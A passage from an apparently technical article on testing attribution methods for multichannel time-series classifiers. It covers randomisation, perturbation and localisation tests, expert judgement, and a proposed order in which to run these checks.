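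Preprocessing can make a task easier too. On the jump data, the linear model scored 0.44 in 2023 and 0.743 in 2024. Serramazza and colleagues stretched or compressed all jumps to the same length in the first study, but added zeros to the end of the shorter ones in the second. The zeros show how long each jump lasted, which may explain part of the gain, although the later figure is also the better of two linear models. If the classifier relies on the zeros, a map that highlights them would be faithful to it, but an athlete would learn nothing about the movement from that map.

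Whether a task needs several channels has to be tested separately. On the military press, ROCKET reached an accuracy of 0.87 with all eight channels and 0.60 with the best single channel, the left elbow. In the two-frequency task, knowing just one wave's frequency is enough to be right 75% of the time, because a high frequency usually means a high sum. Only an accuracy above 75% shows that a classifier combines both frequencies.

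Another check runs the trained classifier on new test recordings, each made by taking every channel from a different recording of the same class. Each channel keeps its own relation to the label, but the relations between channels within a recording disappear. If accuracy stays the same, the dataset can't be used to test whether an explanation handles interactions. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, since it may occur only because the mixed recordings differ from the training data.

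### Random weights and small disturbances

Some checks don't require planting signals or choosing a replacement value. Löffler and colleagues put together six tests and applied them to nine attribution methods. The classification experiments used two convolutional networks and six datasets.

The randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new explanation maps with the original. If a map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned. Layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM often failed this test. The last two modify the gradient to produce cleaner pictures.

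Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map that changes for no reason also passes, as purely random maps did. KernelSHAP did well on this test but poorly on the perturbation test.

Löffler and colleagues test robustness by adding small disturbances to the recording and measuring the largest change in the map. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one recording) were the least robust. Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP were fairly stable. This test only makes sense if the classifier's output stays nearly the same, since a map should change when the classifier's reasoning does. The test can also be slow, and one combination of network and dataset reached the 12-day time limit.

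Two other tests compare maps with each other. The map for the most likely class should differ from the map for the least likely one, and recordings of the same class should have similar maps if they contain similar patterns. Integrated gradients often produced similar maps for the most and least likely classes.

The sixth test, localisation, measures how well the map overlaps with the labelled stretch of a recording. Löffler and colleagues used it on nine-channel sensor data from an electric screwdriver, with a network that labels every time step. Grad-CAM got the top score, which was almost perfect. But the test counts a time step as highlighted if any channel is highlighted there, so it can't detect when a map highlights the wrong channel. Grad-CAM is a variant of the class activation map, so it may not have been able to tell the channels apart.

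No method passed every test on all six datasets. Löffler and colleagues recommend starting with the perturbation and randomisation tests, because a stable, well-localised map is useless if it doesn't describe the network.

### Experts and users

The 2025 doctoral thesis *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* combines automatic tests with expert judgement. AMEE, its perturbation test, alters the data and measures the effect on several independent "referee" classifiers. AMEE's rankings of attribution methods agreed well with planted signals and, on some real datasets, with experts' explanations. In two case studies, one with motion sensors and one with video, experts confirmed that the segments it identified were relevant.

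Using referees makes the result less dependent on one classifier, but a cell can affect the referees' predictions without affecting those of the classifier being explained. Serramazza and colleagues used AMEE in 2023 on recordings whose channels they had joined end to end. AMEE gives the best method in each comparison 1.00 and the worst 0.00, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that a map is good. On the jump data, the test barely separated the best Shapley map, at 1.00, from a random map, at 0.99. On the military press data, the Shapley map scored 1.00 and the random map 0.07.

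Expert knowledge can also suggest that an explanation has misranked particular channels. For the military press, experts rank the elbows first and the hips last, and the accuracy of single-channel classifiers supports this order. The Shapley maps also rank the hips last, but dCAM ranks both hips first. Serramazza and colleagues count this against dCAM. However, dCAM explains dResNet, which may have relied on the hips, for instance because they move differently when a person arches their back. Replacing the two hip channels and measuring how much dResNet's accuracy falls would help show whether the map is wrong or the network did rely on the hips.

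User studies can test whether an explanation is clear, but a clear explanation can still be wrong about the classifier. For example, people found GenFacts' counterfactuals the easiest to interpret, which is evidence only of clarity. A more informative study would give people maps with known channel errors and measure how often they notice the errors.

### Which tests would detect a wrong channel at the right time?

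Perturbation tests can miss this error when the signal is small. Suppose the decisive event in the example ECG is 9 points in lead V1. One map ranks those 9 cells first, while another gives top rank to all 12 leads at the same 9 moments, which is 108 cells. If all attributions are positive, InterpretTime's first step corrupts the top 5% of cells, or 270. That step removes the whole event under either map, so the two maps get similar scores. A map that highlighted only lead II at those moments would score worse if it ranked V1 low.

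| Test | Would it detect a wrong channel at the right time? |
|---|---|
| Ground truth, separate score for channels | Yes |
| Ground truth, average precision over all cells | Partly, if one compares it with the best possible map with identical rows |
| Ground truth, ROC area | Poorly |
| Perturbation test | Only if the steps are small and the true channel ranks low |
| Localisation over time | No |
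| Random weights, robustness, similarity within a class | No, because a consistent error passes |
| Expert judgement | Only if experts know which channel the classifier uses |

A useful control for the perturbation test is to shuffle the rows of each attribution map, which keeps the times but assigns them to random channels, and run the test again. If the shuffled maps score as well as the originals, the test provides no evidence that the original maps identify the right channels.

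One can also fix the time window $W$ that the map highlights and replace one channel at a time within it:

$$D_i=f(X)-f\big(X\text{ with channel }i\text{ replaced during }W\big)$$

Replacing the channel with the highest attribution in the window should cause one of the largest drops. Testing 12 leads one at a time takes 12 extra runs per window for each type of replacement. If all the drops are close to zero, the channels may be duplicates, as in the "either" model. Replacing pairs of channels, or all channels except one, would show whether they are.

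### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first in this order, along with those that can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Check the dataset.** Train a linear model on the cells and a classifier on each single channel. If either comes close to the full classifier, choose another dataset for comparing explanation methods.
2. **Randomise the weights.** Reject any method whose maps hardly change.
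3. **Plant a signal in a random channel.** Train the same type of network on it, and measure time precision and channel precision separately, as described earlier.
4. **Run the perturbation test on the classifier in use.** Take small steps, use at least three clearly different kinds of replacement value, and report each class and each replacement separately. Include random maps and maps with shuffled rows as controls.
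5. **Replace channels within the highlighted windows.** Test single channels first, then pairs if the single drops are small.
6. **Repeat the explanation.** Add slight noise to the recordings, and retrain the classifier several times if the result will decide which sensors to keep.
7. **Ask experts last.** By then, a disagreement is more likely to reveal something about the classifier than an error in the map.
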